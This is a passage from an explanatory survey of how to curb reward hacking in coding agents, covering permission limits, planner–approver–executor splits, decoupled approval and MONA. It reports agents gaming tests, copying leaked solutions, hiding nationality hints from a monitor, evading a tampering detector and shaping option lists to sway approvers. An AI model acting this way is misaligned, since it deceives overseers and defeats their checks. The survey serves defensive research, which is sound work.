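Recent reports from teams that train coding agents describe extensive work to restrict access, usually prompted by unexpected reward hacking. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, found that in one early run, agents copied existing reference code in 12.33% of their attempts at one kind of programming task. These copies made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward, so much of what training reinforced on those tasks was copying. The team deleted the leaked code, isolated the test files, and now restores them before scoring.

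*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 training environments gave the model some form of the reference solution. In one collection of tasks, the message after each failed submission listed every hidden test by name. Most leaks have more ordinary causes. A coding environment is usually a copy of a real project as it was just before someone fixed a bug, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that careless preparation can leave the fix in the project's version history.

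Saltzer and Schroeder recommended granting access only to what a user needs and refusing everything else by default, instead of listing what to forbid. *AuraForge* (2026) describes trying the alternative, hiding only the parts of each project's history that contained the reference solution. Agents kept exploiting what remained, because developers build a feature through many small changes, so the team removed the whole history. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a mixed approach, which cleans the environments and also checks tool calls before they run, using rules based on cheating the team has already seen, which can't cover tricks nobody has noticed.

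Refusing everything by default can break honest work. *One to More, More to One* (2026) kept some older version labels because certain projects can't be built without them. Cutting off the network can also stop legitimate tasks from running. *Avalon-M1* reports that the network couldn't always be cut off because many tasks download other software during set-up, even though downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores in one collection. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the testing company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks along with their answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes cutting off the network but keeping the outside software each project needs on the machine, so that agents could still rebuild the project offline.

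The papers defend against tampering in much the same way, by scoring the agent's work in an environment the agent has never had access to. *AuraForge* starts a fresh environment, discards any edits to files that the tests use, and only then adds the security tests. *One to More, More to One* applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and runs its own tests there, so nothing else the agent did during the run can affect the reward.

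To find leaks they hadn't thought of, the *MiMo-V2.6* team had another agent search the environments for ways to cheat. It found many that the team had never seen during training. They fixed these and repeated the search, which kept finding new weaknesses, until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. They also checked for cheating during training and set the reward of every confirmed cheat to zero before working out which attempts to strengthen. In the earlier example of a broken task, the single cheat would get no reward, so training wouldn't strengthen it.

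Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. With about 25,000 attempts in each batch, that could mean up to 500 cases per batch, and the figure leaves out any cheats that the checks missed. The team also tried to reduce the model's tendency to cheat. They took early cases of cheating, had the model reflect on its mistake and continue properly, and trained it on the corrected versions. They say this improved the model's alignment but don't give a figure for this step alone.

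*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that reviewed commercial contracts and scored 47 out of 47 by reading answers left over from earlier runs. Their score fell to 68.1% in a clean sandbox, though part of the drop may have come from losing their tools, which the sandbox also removed. A badly written test case had accidentally exposed the cheating. Its official answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation, which no honest reviewer would do, so a perfect score meant that the agents had seen the answers. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. They can reveal a leak that nobody has located, but they would miss an agent that noticed the absurd answer and chose not to copy it.

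Permissions also can't remove what a model already remembers. In one *Avalon-M1* environment, a model bet on cricket matches and won 61.8% of its bets, against the 57.5% expected from well-calibrated odds. It had probably seen some of the results in its initial training data. To rule that out, the team would need to test it on matches played after the data was collected.

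## Separating planning from action

Restricting permissions gives an agent fewer ways to cheat, but the agent still does the whole job. Another approach splits the job so that the component that decides on an edit can't make it. Many companies have a similar rule for payments, called separation of duties, that stops an employee who requests a transfer from also releasing it.

People use "separating planning from action" for at least four designs, which protect against different things. It helps to check each design against the four premises of the argument for expecting reward hacking: the measure differs from the goal, something searches for high scores, the agent has enough authority to exploit the difference, and nobody catches the behaviour before it is rewarded.

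### Four designs with one name

Many coding agents have a planning mode, where the agent can read the project but not change it. In the invoice project, the agent would read the tax file and the three failing tests, then propose a repair, such as rounding the tax on each line before adding up the total. If the developer likes the proposal, they switch the agent to its working mode, where it can edit files. Until the switch, the agent can't tamper with anything, which weakens the third premise, and the developer may spot a bad plan, which weakens the fourth. But the agent can still read a leaked solution while planning. After the switch, it regains all its permissions, and planning mode doesn't make it follow the plan.

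In another design, the planner writes out every step before it sees any results, and a separate component carries the steps out. The plan might be to change the rounding in the tax file, run the tests and report the result. If the tests still fail, the job ends. This weakens the second premise, because the agent can't keep retrying until something passes, but the planner may already have learned in training to include a step that edits the tests. A fixed plan also limits prompt injection, since text that turns up during the run can't add steps. However, the planner has to guess which file is at fault before the first test run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) attributes a milder variant, which separates abstract planning from concrete planning, to a system called ACE.

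A third design keeps the loop but divides it among a planner, an approver and an executor. The planner proposes an edit to the tax file, the approver permits it, the executor makes it, and the planner learns what happened. If the planner then proposes an edit to a test, the approver can refuse. This division weakens the third premise, because the planner has no authority of its own, and the fourth, because the approver may catch the cheat. It does little about the second, because the planner can keep trying to get past the tests, and now the approver as well.

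*Parallax* (2026) describes a strict version of this separation. The language model runs in a process without access to files, the network or any tool, and can only send requests to a second process, which executes actions but can't reason about them. The system must stay secure even if an attacker takes over the model completely.

Finally, an advisory system never acts. The developer asks why the tests fail, reads the answer and edits the code by hand. This design weakens the third premise more than any other does, because the system can affect the project only through what the developer reads and decides to do. It may not weaken the second premise, since a chatbot that only gives advice can still flatter its raters.

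### Looking for answers in a read-only mode

A leaked solution is as useful for writing a plan as for making an edit. *Coding or Cheating?*, by Yuntao Gui, examined whether agents look for one when they can only read files. Gui ran eight models from Chinese developers three times each on 20 hard tasks, for a total of 480 runs. The tasks were changes to three large open-source projects: the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM. Every model worked in the same harness, in a planning mode that let it read files but not change them. Gui cut off the network and removed all later versions of the code, so there was no official fix to find.

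Nearly all the models looked for an existing fix anyway. They usually started honestly, then searched the project's history when they got stuck. Some went on to search the rest of the machine. In one run, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere on the disk. It found nothing and went back to writing its plan.

Only two tasks drew no attempts from any of the eight models: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing label for an image format. Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. It made one search that Gui's categories flag, but Gui considers the search ordinary engineering for that task, which was to repair a broken build.

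The planning mode prevented edits, but the searches could still have leaked data if the sandbox had not been cleaned up. On a developer's own computer, they could have reached other projects and stored passwords.

The experiment can't show whether separating planning from action makes agents look for answers less often, because Gui never ran the same tasks in a mode where the agents could act. An agent that only has to write a plan may be under less pressure from the tests, but it also can't run them to check its work, which Thaman suggested may encourage shortcuts.

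The results don't give a rate of cheating either, because Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke it and recorded which kinds of search each model made at least once in three runs. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible because several developers have found such leaks in their own environments, but the experiment didn't compare models with different training.

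### Policy, authorization and execution

Xiang (2026), in *Structural Enforcement of Goal Integrity in AI Agents via Separation-of-Powers Architecture*, works out a planner, approver and executor in detail. The name of the design, Policy-Execution-Authorization, uses "policy" for the planner, which is a language model. Xiang assumes the worst about this model, so the security proofs are meant to hold whatever it produces. In the invoice project, the design would work roughly like this:

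1. The developer types "make the failing tests pass". The system computes a fingerprint of the request, a short code that ties later proposals to it.
2. The planner turns the request into a structured proposal. This names a type of task from a fixed list, the permissions the task needs, and a short chain of reasons linking the proposal to the request.
3. The approver looks up the type of task in a table that people maintain. The table gives the smallest set of permissions for each type, and the approver rejects a proposal that asks for more.
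4. The approver checks that the fingerprint matches. A separate model also has to rate the proposal as close enough in meaning to the original request.
5. More checks follow, including human approval where the organisation requires it, an assessment by another language model, and a set of fixed rules that can veto anything.
6. If the proposal passes, the approver issues a signed token. The token permits one action, works once and expires after 30 to 300 seconds.
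7. The executor checks the token, carries out the action and returns only a status code to the planner. If the planner wants to try something else, the new proposal starts again at the table.

Another filter checks outgoing text for threats and coercion. The planner can't read the approver's log, because it could use the log to learn the limits of the rules, though it still learns a little about them from every rejection.

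Taken literally, a rule of returning only status codes would keep the planner in the invoice job from seeing the totals that the tests expected. The planner couldn't copy those totals into the program, but it would also lose the clue that led it to the tax file.

Xiang states six theorems. The table gives the four that matter most here.

| What Xiang proves | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| No action runs without a valid token | The signing key stays secret, the cryptography is sound, and the executor has no other way to run an action |
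| No action runs if the fixed rules reject it | People wrote the rules correctly |
| No action exceeds the permissions for its type of task | The table of permissions is correct and complete, and no AI can change it |
| Every action traces back to the request and resembles it in meaning | All of this, and the planner doesn't construct a convincing link to the request while pursuing another goal |

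The guarantee about tokens follows almost directly from how Xiang defines the system, since only one rule lets an action change anything and that rule requires a token. The guarantee is still useful because it reduces a question about a language model's behaviour to one about ordinary software, which engineers know how to test. The guarantee about tracing actions to the request is much weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the planner doesn't disguise its goal, which is what a worried developer would most want proved. Xiang acknowledges that the theorem ensures traceability but not that the goal is correct. The proofs are also sketches, and Xiang leaves completing the computer-checked versions of the last two to future work.

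Xiang's design may not stop an agent from editing its own tests. It sorts permissions by kind of resource, operation and scope, which allows at most 100 combinations. An edit to the tax file and an edit to a test file both count as writing a file within the current session, so the approver has no reason to treat them differently unless somebody adds a rule that names the test folder. The check on meaning is unlikely to help, because "change the tests so that they pass" is at least as close to the developer's request as a plan about rounding tax. Even with the test folder protected, the planner could hard-code the expected totals through a permitted edit to the source code. Xiang says the design can't stop actions that are authorised but harmful.

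Xiang built a prototype and attacked it in a mock environment. None of 10,000 hostile inputs led to an unauthorised action. On 5,000 tasks that gave the planner an incentive to disguise a different goal, attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 41.2% without the check on meaning. The two results are compatible because the approver had authorised the actions in the successful attacks, even though they served the wrong goal.

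The prototype also required a similarity score of at least 0.82, while the design's default is 0.40, so an installation using the default would presumably let more through. When Xiang compared two sets of rules, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time with 12 permitted combinations and 7.4% with 31. The separation between the components was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how much authority the rules granted. None of these tests gave the planner a score to raise, so they are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

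An approver also needs information that the planner can't falsify. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which agents propose actions, a rule engine decides whether to allow them, and a third layer issues the permission to act. This protection holds only as long as uncompromised components certify the information the rule engine receives. If a rule allowed edits to outdated tests and the approver relied on the planner to identify them, the planner would in effect be approving its own edits.

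The same thing can happen when both parties are agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents took another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

### Open agencies and Scientist AI

Xiang's approver relies mainly on rules that people write in advance. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a looser arrangement that relies on disagreement. In his open agency model, several generative models produce different plans, several critics help people choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. People discard most of the plans, as they already do with most of what a language model writes.

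For the invoice project, a developer might ask five models for a repair. Three might propose fixing the rounding, one hard-coding the totals and one editing the tests. Seeing the plans side by side would make the two cheats much easier to spot, so the design mainly weakens the fourth premise. However, choosing the plan that critics rate highest also applies optimisation pressure. This is safe only if the critics fail in different ways, and models with similar training may well miss the same flaws.

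Drexler stresses that his model describes roles, and that one very capable system could fill any or all of them. He also thinks single agents may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks such as driving or board games. His model suits projects like building a factory, which already involve many skills and a lot of coordination, but it might not be worth the effort for a task as small as fixing three failing tests.

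A reader commenting on Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* objected that a system can drift towards bad results even if every part is well behaved, as corporations made up of decent people sometimes do. The reader also doubted that the goals of a divided system are necessarily easy to change. Both points are fair, and Drexler's sketch is too general to resolve them, so they have to be settled for a particular design.

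In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose an adviser called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. They suggest it could help researchers, help build more advanced AI safely, and serve as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes a specified harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch, a case close to the invoice project.

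The guardrail's usefulness depends on what the developer asks it. An honest predictor will correctly predict that the tests will pass after the agent rewrites them. If the developer asks whether customers will get wrong invoices, it should predict that too, and the system can then block the change. Such an adviser could therefore weaken the first premise, which the other designs leave intact, because the developer can ask about the goal directly instead of relying on the pass count. This only works if the predictor has enough information about invoices and the developer thinks to ask about them.

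Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that such a predictor is unlikely to develop goals of its own. It has three main parts:

- The training data records most text as a claim that somebody made. A boast or a threat is then something for the predictor to explain, and gives it less reason to imitate the speaker.
- Nothing that happens after people use a prediction feeds back into training. A predictor therefore earns nothing by steering its users, which removes much of the second premise.
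- To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Predictors that happen to do this should be very rare, and training has no signal that leads towards them.

They use these ideas to prove that training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. They also specify what the conversion of text into recorded claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

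LawZero, the organisation behind the work, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says it doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor. The last exclusion matters most for coding agents, because a company that added Scientist AI as a guardrail would still have a planner trained to make tests pass, and the proof doesn't cover that planner.

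### Plans written to win approval

Dividing the work creates a new measure, the approver's verdict. Any realistic approver will accept some bad plans, so training that rewards a planner for approval can also reward bad plans. A planner that aims to repair the program will submit such a plan only by mistake, but one that aims for approval has a reason to look for them, and will find more as it becomes more capable.

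How much harm an approver's errors do depends on how the planner searches. Suppose an approver rates 100 plans, and its errors vary as much as the plans' true quality, where both are independent and normally distributed. On average, the top-rated plan will score about 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above the mean. About half of that will be real quality and half will be error, so the approver badly overrates the plan but still chooses one much better than average. This assumes the errors are random. If the planner has learned what the approver overlooks, it can offer 100 plans that score well only because of the approver's errors.

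People are not very good at telling which plans will work, even when nobody is trying to fool them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025), 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models, producing 4,388 attempts to follow a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. The plans people preferred were not reliably the ones that helped, and people did about as well with plans they had liked less. They tended to prefer plans with surface features such as brevity and similarity to the question, which didn't predict success. Models asked to judge the plans didn't accurately predict which would help either. These plans were for answering questions, and an experienced developer reading a plan for a code repair may do better. Still, approval based on how a plan reads looks like a weak measure of whether the plan will work.

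One reply is that an approver only has to be good enough that the planner can't find its mistakes. A small set of possible actions makes that much easier, so Xiang's fixed list of task types helps. But the list limits only the kind of action the planner proposes, and an edit to a program can contain almost anything.

Another reply is that the alternatives to approval have the same problem. A developer could try to train a planner to care about correct invoices for their own sake, but the training would still rely on someone's imperfect judgement of which invoices are correct, and could give the planner a slightly different goal. This is a good reason not to expect an easy substitute for approval, but it doesn't make approvers any harder to fool.

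The objection applies most strongly to planners trained on their approvers' verdicts. If a company keeps those verdicts out of training, the planner has much less opportunity to learn the approver's weaknesses. It could still exploit them to some extent during a run, by rewording a rejected plan until it passes. Deciding what training should reward instead is a separate problem.

### Who draws up the options?

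A planner without authority to act still decides which plans the approver sees. In the invoice project, it might offer a two-week rewrite of the billing code, a quick change to tests it calls outdated, or a patch that hard-codes the totals. If it leaves out the only good option, a one-line correction to the rounding, a busy developer may well choose the change to the tests.

In *Towards Selection as Power* (2026), de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz of the Spanish bank Santander use the term "selection power" for influence over a decision through which options are presented and how. It includes leaving options out, ranking them and slanting the arguments for them. Rules that check each action don't detect this influence, because a list can be misleading even when every option on it is permissible.

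One proposed remedy is to have a simple program without goals or memory, rather than the agent, generate the options. The program generates more than necessary, and the agent can only score them and give reasons. Another program discards options that break the rules or score too low, then draws from the rest by weighted lottery. The agent can't predict the draw because the system reveals the random numbers only after scoring. Before a person sees the result, a final check requires arguments for and against each option and shuffles the order.

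They tested this on 15 simulated banking tasks, such as detecting fraud, with an agent that tried to manipulate the outcome. With every safeguard on, 45% of the attacks still biased what the system presented without triggering a block. Removing the rule that keeps the options varied raised this to 57%. Averaged over all the configurations tested, inflating the scores of favoured options worked 83% of the time, slanting the arguments worked 30% of the time, and manipulating the order never worked.

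The safeguards therefore reduced the agent's influence without coming close to removing it. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz say they aimed to stop an agent from guaranteeing an outcome, and that some concentration of influence remains. They didn't test the most worrying tactic, leaving out a good option, because their agent never controlled the list of options. That is reasonable as engineering, but it means the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the tactic does or how much their remedy helps.

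The remedy also needs a separate source of options. In the experiment, the program drew on a ready-made pool of candidates. No such pool exists for repairs to an invoice program, and coming up with a good repair is what the developer wanted the planner to do. Using several planners, as Drexler suggests, is more practical here because one may propose the correction that another left out. The developer should also be able to reject the whole list, which takes little effort and removes the pressure to pick the least bad option.

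### Vague plans and exact ones

If the planner submits "resolve the three test failures" and the approver agrees, the executor still has to decide whether to correct the rounding, hard-code the totals or edit the tests. If the executor is another language model under pressure to finish, the system is equivalent to the original agent with an approval step added.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, describes a design in which one module decides which types of action are permissible, another chooses the concrete steps, and a guard checks those steps. In their example, the first module might require an AI therapist to "assess self-harm risk". The therapist has to do this by producing particular words, and many different conversations would fit the description. Jahn and colleagues say that deciding whether a concrete step counts as an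 instance of the permitted type is far from trivial. The guard therefore has to make much the same judgement that the approver avoided by accepting a general description.

Drexler argues that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. An approver could insist that a plan name the file, the change and the reason for it. The *Parallax* design enforces this more strictly. Its executor can't reason, so it can't fill gaps in a plan, and it makes no edit that the plan doesn't specify.

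An exact plan leaves the executor less room to cheat than a vague one, but it takes the approver longer to check and gives the planner more places to hide a cheat. A developer can judge the plan "round the tax on each line" in a few seconds. A plan that spells out 40 changed lines of code takes longer to check, and a hard-coded total is easier to hide in it.

An exact plan also requires the planner to know in advance what the tests will show, which it didn't in the invoice project. The planner could instead propose one exact edit at a time and wait for each result. Every proposal would then be short enough to check, and the executor would have no discretion, but the approver would have to judge every step of a job that can take hundreds of steps.

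## Rewarding a plan without rewarding its result

Splitting an agent into a planner and an executor takes away the planner's permissions, but training may still reward the planner for cheating. Suppose a company trains the planner in the invoice project on how many tests pass after the executor finishes. A plan to "bring the expected totals up to date" may lead the executor to rewrite the tests so that they all pass. Training then makes such plans more likely.

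*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in an experiment with invented loan applications. One model rewrote each application as a summary, to remove the applicant's nationality. A second model, with frozen weights, read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan. The researchers rewarded the first model for the quality of the second model's decisions. They had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, so conveying it could earn the first model more reward. The first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

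Rewarding the final result can also reinforce mistakes that something else corrected. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training coding agents, points out that a harness often helps a model recover from a malformed request. If the run later succeeds, the malformed request is rewarded too. The team now ends a run with zero reward as soon as the model makes such a request. This deals with malformed requests, but a well-formed plan to rewrite the tests would still earn the full reward. To prevent that, the company has to stop rewarding the planner for the effects of its plans.

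### Taking one action and judging another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) replaced rewards for results with approval from an overseer, either a person or a program. The overseer rates how good an action is in the agent's current situation, taking into account the action's long-term consequences. The rating is used only as training feedback and doesn't permit or block any action.

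Approval alone does not prevent reward hacking if an action can change its own rating. An agent that breaks into the rating system and adds ten points to the next rating will get a high rating for the break-in. In decoupled approval, the agent therefore draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the overseer rates the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the rated action.

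Suppose an honest repair deserves a rating of 1, and tampering deserves 0 but adds a bonus of $c = 10$ to the next rating. The agent currently chooses each half the time.

| Action judged | Ordinary training | Decoupled, agent repaired | Decoupled, agent tampered | Decoupled, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1 | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, the overseer always judges the action the agent takes, so tampering adds the bonus to its own score and beats repair by 9 points. With decoupling, the bonus is added just as often when the overseer is judging a repair. Both actions therefore gain 5 points on average, and repair keeps the 1-point lead it would have without tampering.

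The general argument is short. Let $\delta(k)$ be the rating that action $k$ deserves, $c_a$ the bonus produced by the action $a$ that the agent carried out, and $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ the change in the model's weights that makes $k$ more likely. The average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k) + c_a)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_a]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big].$$

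The bonus separates from the rest because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The last factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and no update can raise them all:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \sum_k \pi(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k) = \nabla \sum_k \pi(k) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

On average, that leaves the update that an overseer nobody had tampered with would have produced. Individual updates still contain the bonus, though, so a large bonus makes training noisier.

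The proof assumes that the bonus is the same whichever action the overseer is judging. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. In the example, suppose tampering adds ten points only to ratings of tampering. If the agent tampers with probability $p$, a judged act of tampering gets $10p$ on average, against 1 for a repair. Training favours tampering if the agent already does it more than 10% of the time, and discourages it otherwise. Uesato and colleagues suspected that decoupling could still work if such actions were rare enough, but they didn't prove it.

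Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The agents were small neural networks that collected apples in a 3D simulation. The simulation stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move. The table gives the results for the main task.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
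| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval, before any decoupling. An agent trained on approval had no reason to look for the blocks, and tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

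The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to get past the detector, and did so in 46% of episodes. The detector had worked almost perfectly on an agent that hadn't trained against it.

The overseer in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so its ratings were almost always right. A person would make more mistakes, especially because decoupling means rating actions the agent didn't take.

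### Myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose each action $a_i$ so as to maximise the rewards from that step onwards:

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA cuts off everything after the current step and adds the overseer's forecast:

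$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

The term $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step led to.

In the invoice project, ordinary training would reward the agent for editing the tests if they then passed. Under MONA, the reward for that edit would depend only on how good an idea the overseer thinks it is.

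MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which no single step is enough to carry out the hack. The overseer doesn't have to spot the hack, because an early step that is useful only as preparation for it will look pointless and get no extra reward. Farquhar and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of finding a hack and then patching the reward, which works only for hacks that somebody notices.

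Decoupled approval also trained agents one step at a time. MONA is simpler to use because it doesn't need the second, hypothetical action, but it can still reward an action that immediately corrupts its own rating. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams like those described earlier to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making an action look better to a human rater than it is.

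### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the experiment closest to the invoice project, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem described in words, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they believe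 this affected what it learned.

In the second setting, one model both rewrote the loan applications and decided on them. After ordinary training, it scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its decisions got much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without that information, and the same change made no difference to its decisions. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, but they almost never mentioned it. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and ordinary training still produced hidden hints. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

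The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, where the agent should push only one into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera with one of the boxes can push in both and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, recomputed the rates of hacking and intended behaviour from the original team's released data. They were 91.5% and 7.7% with ordinary training, and 0% and 99.9% with MONA.

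Farquhar and colleagues also let agents in the grid learn from rewards several steps ahead. Longer horizons made hacking more likely, but the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well when the forecast was noisier. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons let the agent do the task well without hacking.

The 99.9% figure depends on an overseer with perfect foresight, since the forecasts came from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced these forecasts with two simple learned classifiers. One predicted whether a move was part of the intended behaviour and the other whether it was part of a hack, and Heath used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

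This result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath acknowledges that an agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to hack. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

### How much may the overseer know?

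If the overseer watches a step's outcome and bases the rating on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of intermediate arrangements. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the job personally and asks whether the step would help. This is also the most restrictive, because it rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the step would be if the agent carried on, without looking at what the agent then does.

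More accurate forecasts can be less safe. In the loan task, a company might use a prediction market, where people bet on the result, to forecast how well each summary will score. Traders who noticed the hints about nationality would correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary and unknowingly reinforce the hack.

The frozen decision-maker in the loan experiment had the same effect more directly. The researchers used its own decisions as the forecast, so the planner learned to influence those decisions. A company that trains a planner under MONA therefore has to keep the executor's results from affecting the approval, even if the executor never learns.

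### Judging the future by today's reward

An agent could also lose its reason to tamper because of how it evaluates its plans. Everitt and colleagues analyse an idea that they trace to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent imagines the futures that its plans would lead to and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force then. An ordinary agent planning at time $k$ maximises the first sum below, and an agent of the proposed kind maximises the second:

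$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

If the plan were to rewrite the three failing tests, the second agent would run the original tests on the resulting program. The program would still fail them, so the plan would be worthless.

Such an agent gains nothing by improving its future rewards, but it may gain by preventing a change to them. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, an agent that foresees how the user's correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the agent plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions. The agent then doesn't avoid the user or alter the reward function, and it ends up collecting diamonds. However, it also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

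The method fails if the agent can falsify the reward function's inputs. The self-driving car with the faulty GPS receiver would still receive full reward under its present rule. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings, which works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. The method also doesn't help with a badly chosen measure. If the present tests miss a class of invoices, an agent that relies on them can still exploit the gap.

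It also requires an agent that consults an explicit reward function as it plans. If Turner is right, a language model trained by reinforcement learning may instead act only from learned habits, which can include editing tests.

### One set of weights or three

A divided system can use a separate model for each role or one model for all of them. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, studied this choice with models that translate planning problems from English into a formal language. An ordinary program called a solver then looks for a plan. The solver can confirm that the translated problem has a solution, but it can't check whether the translation matches the problem the user described. A model can therefore raise its score by dropping a difficult goal. When the researchers trained a model on the solver's result alone, 35.7% of the translations that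 the solver accepted no longer matched the task.

In their own system, one model plays three roles. The Actor writes a translation, the Judge predicts whether the solver will accept it, and the Editor repairs rejected ones. This reduced the share of mismatches to 6.4%. The Actor gets its own reward, based on its first draft, for a reason shown by a simple proof. If the Editor can repair every draft into something the solver accepts in the same number of steps, a reward for the final version is the same for correct and incorrect drafts. A planner rewarded only for what its executor achieves has much the same problem. Unlike MONA, this system still rewards a result, because the Actor's reward depends on whether the solver accepts the draft.

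Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem which suggests that sharing weights among the Actor, Judge and Editor makes cheating harder, even though their permissions work better against cheating when kept separate. They estimate how much small changes to the weights can raise the Actor's reward without making its translations more correct, provided the changes don't affect the Judge or the Editor. With separate models, this gain grows with $\sqrt{P}$, where $P$ is the number of parameters in the Actor. With shared weights, it grows at most with $\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the number of parameters that belong only to the Actor. In their system these are about 1.67% of the model, which makes the limit roughly an eighth as large.

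The intuition is that when the roles share a model, the Actor can't change much unless the Judge and the Editor change too. To turn this into a theorem, Zhang and colleagues assume that every change to the shared weights affects the Judge, the Editor or both, and that the direction that favours hacking is random. Neither assumption is obviously true of a real model. The theorem also doesn't account for changes that raise all three rewards together. Such changes are quite possible, because all three roles learn from the same solver and could all gain reward from the same flaw in it.

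The experiment doesn't establish that separate models cheat more than a shared one. In one domain, three separate models solved none of the problems while the shared model solved 71%, but failing to solve problems isn't evidence of cheating. Sharing weights may also give the Judge the same blind spots as the Actor. The theorem is about training, not permissions, so a company can still run the same weights as two processes and let only one of them edit files.

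### Mistaken overseers and unforeseen plans

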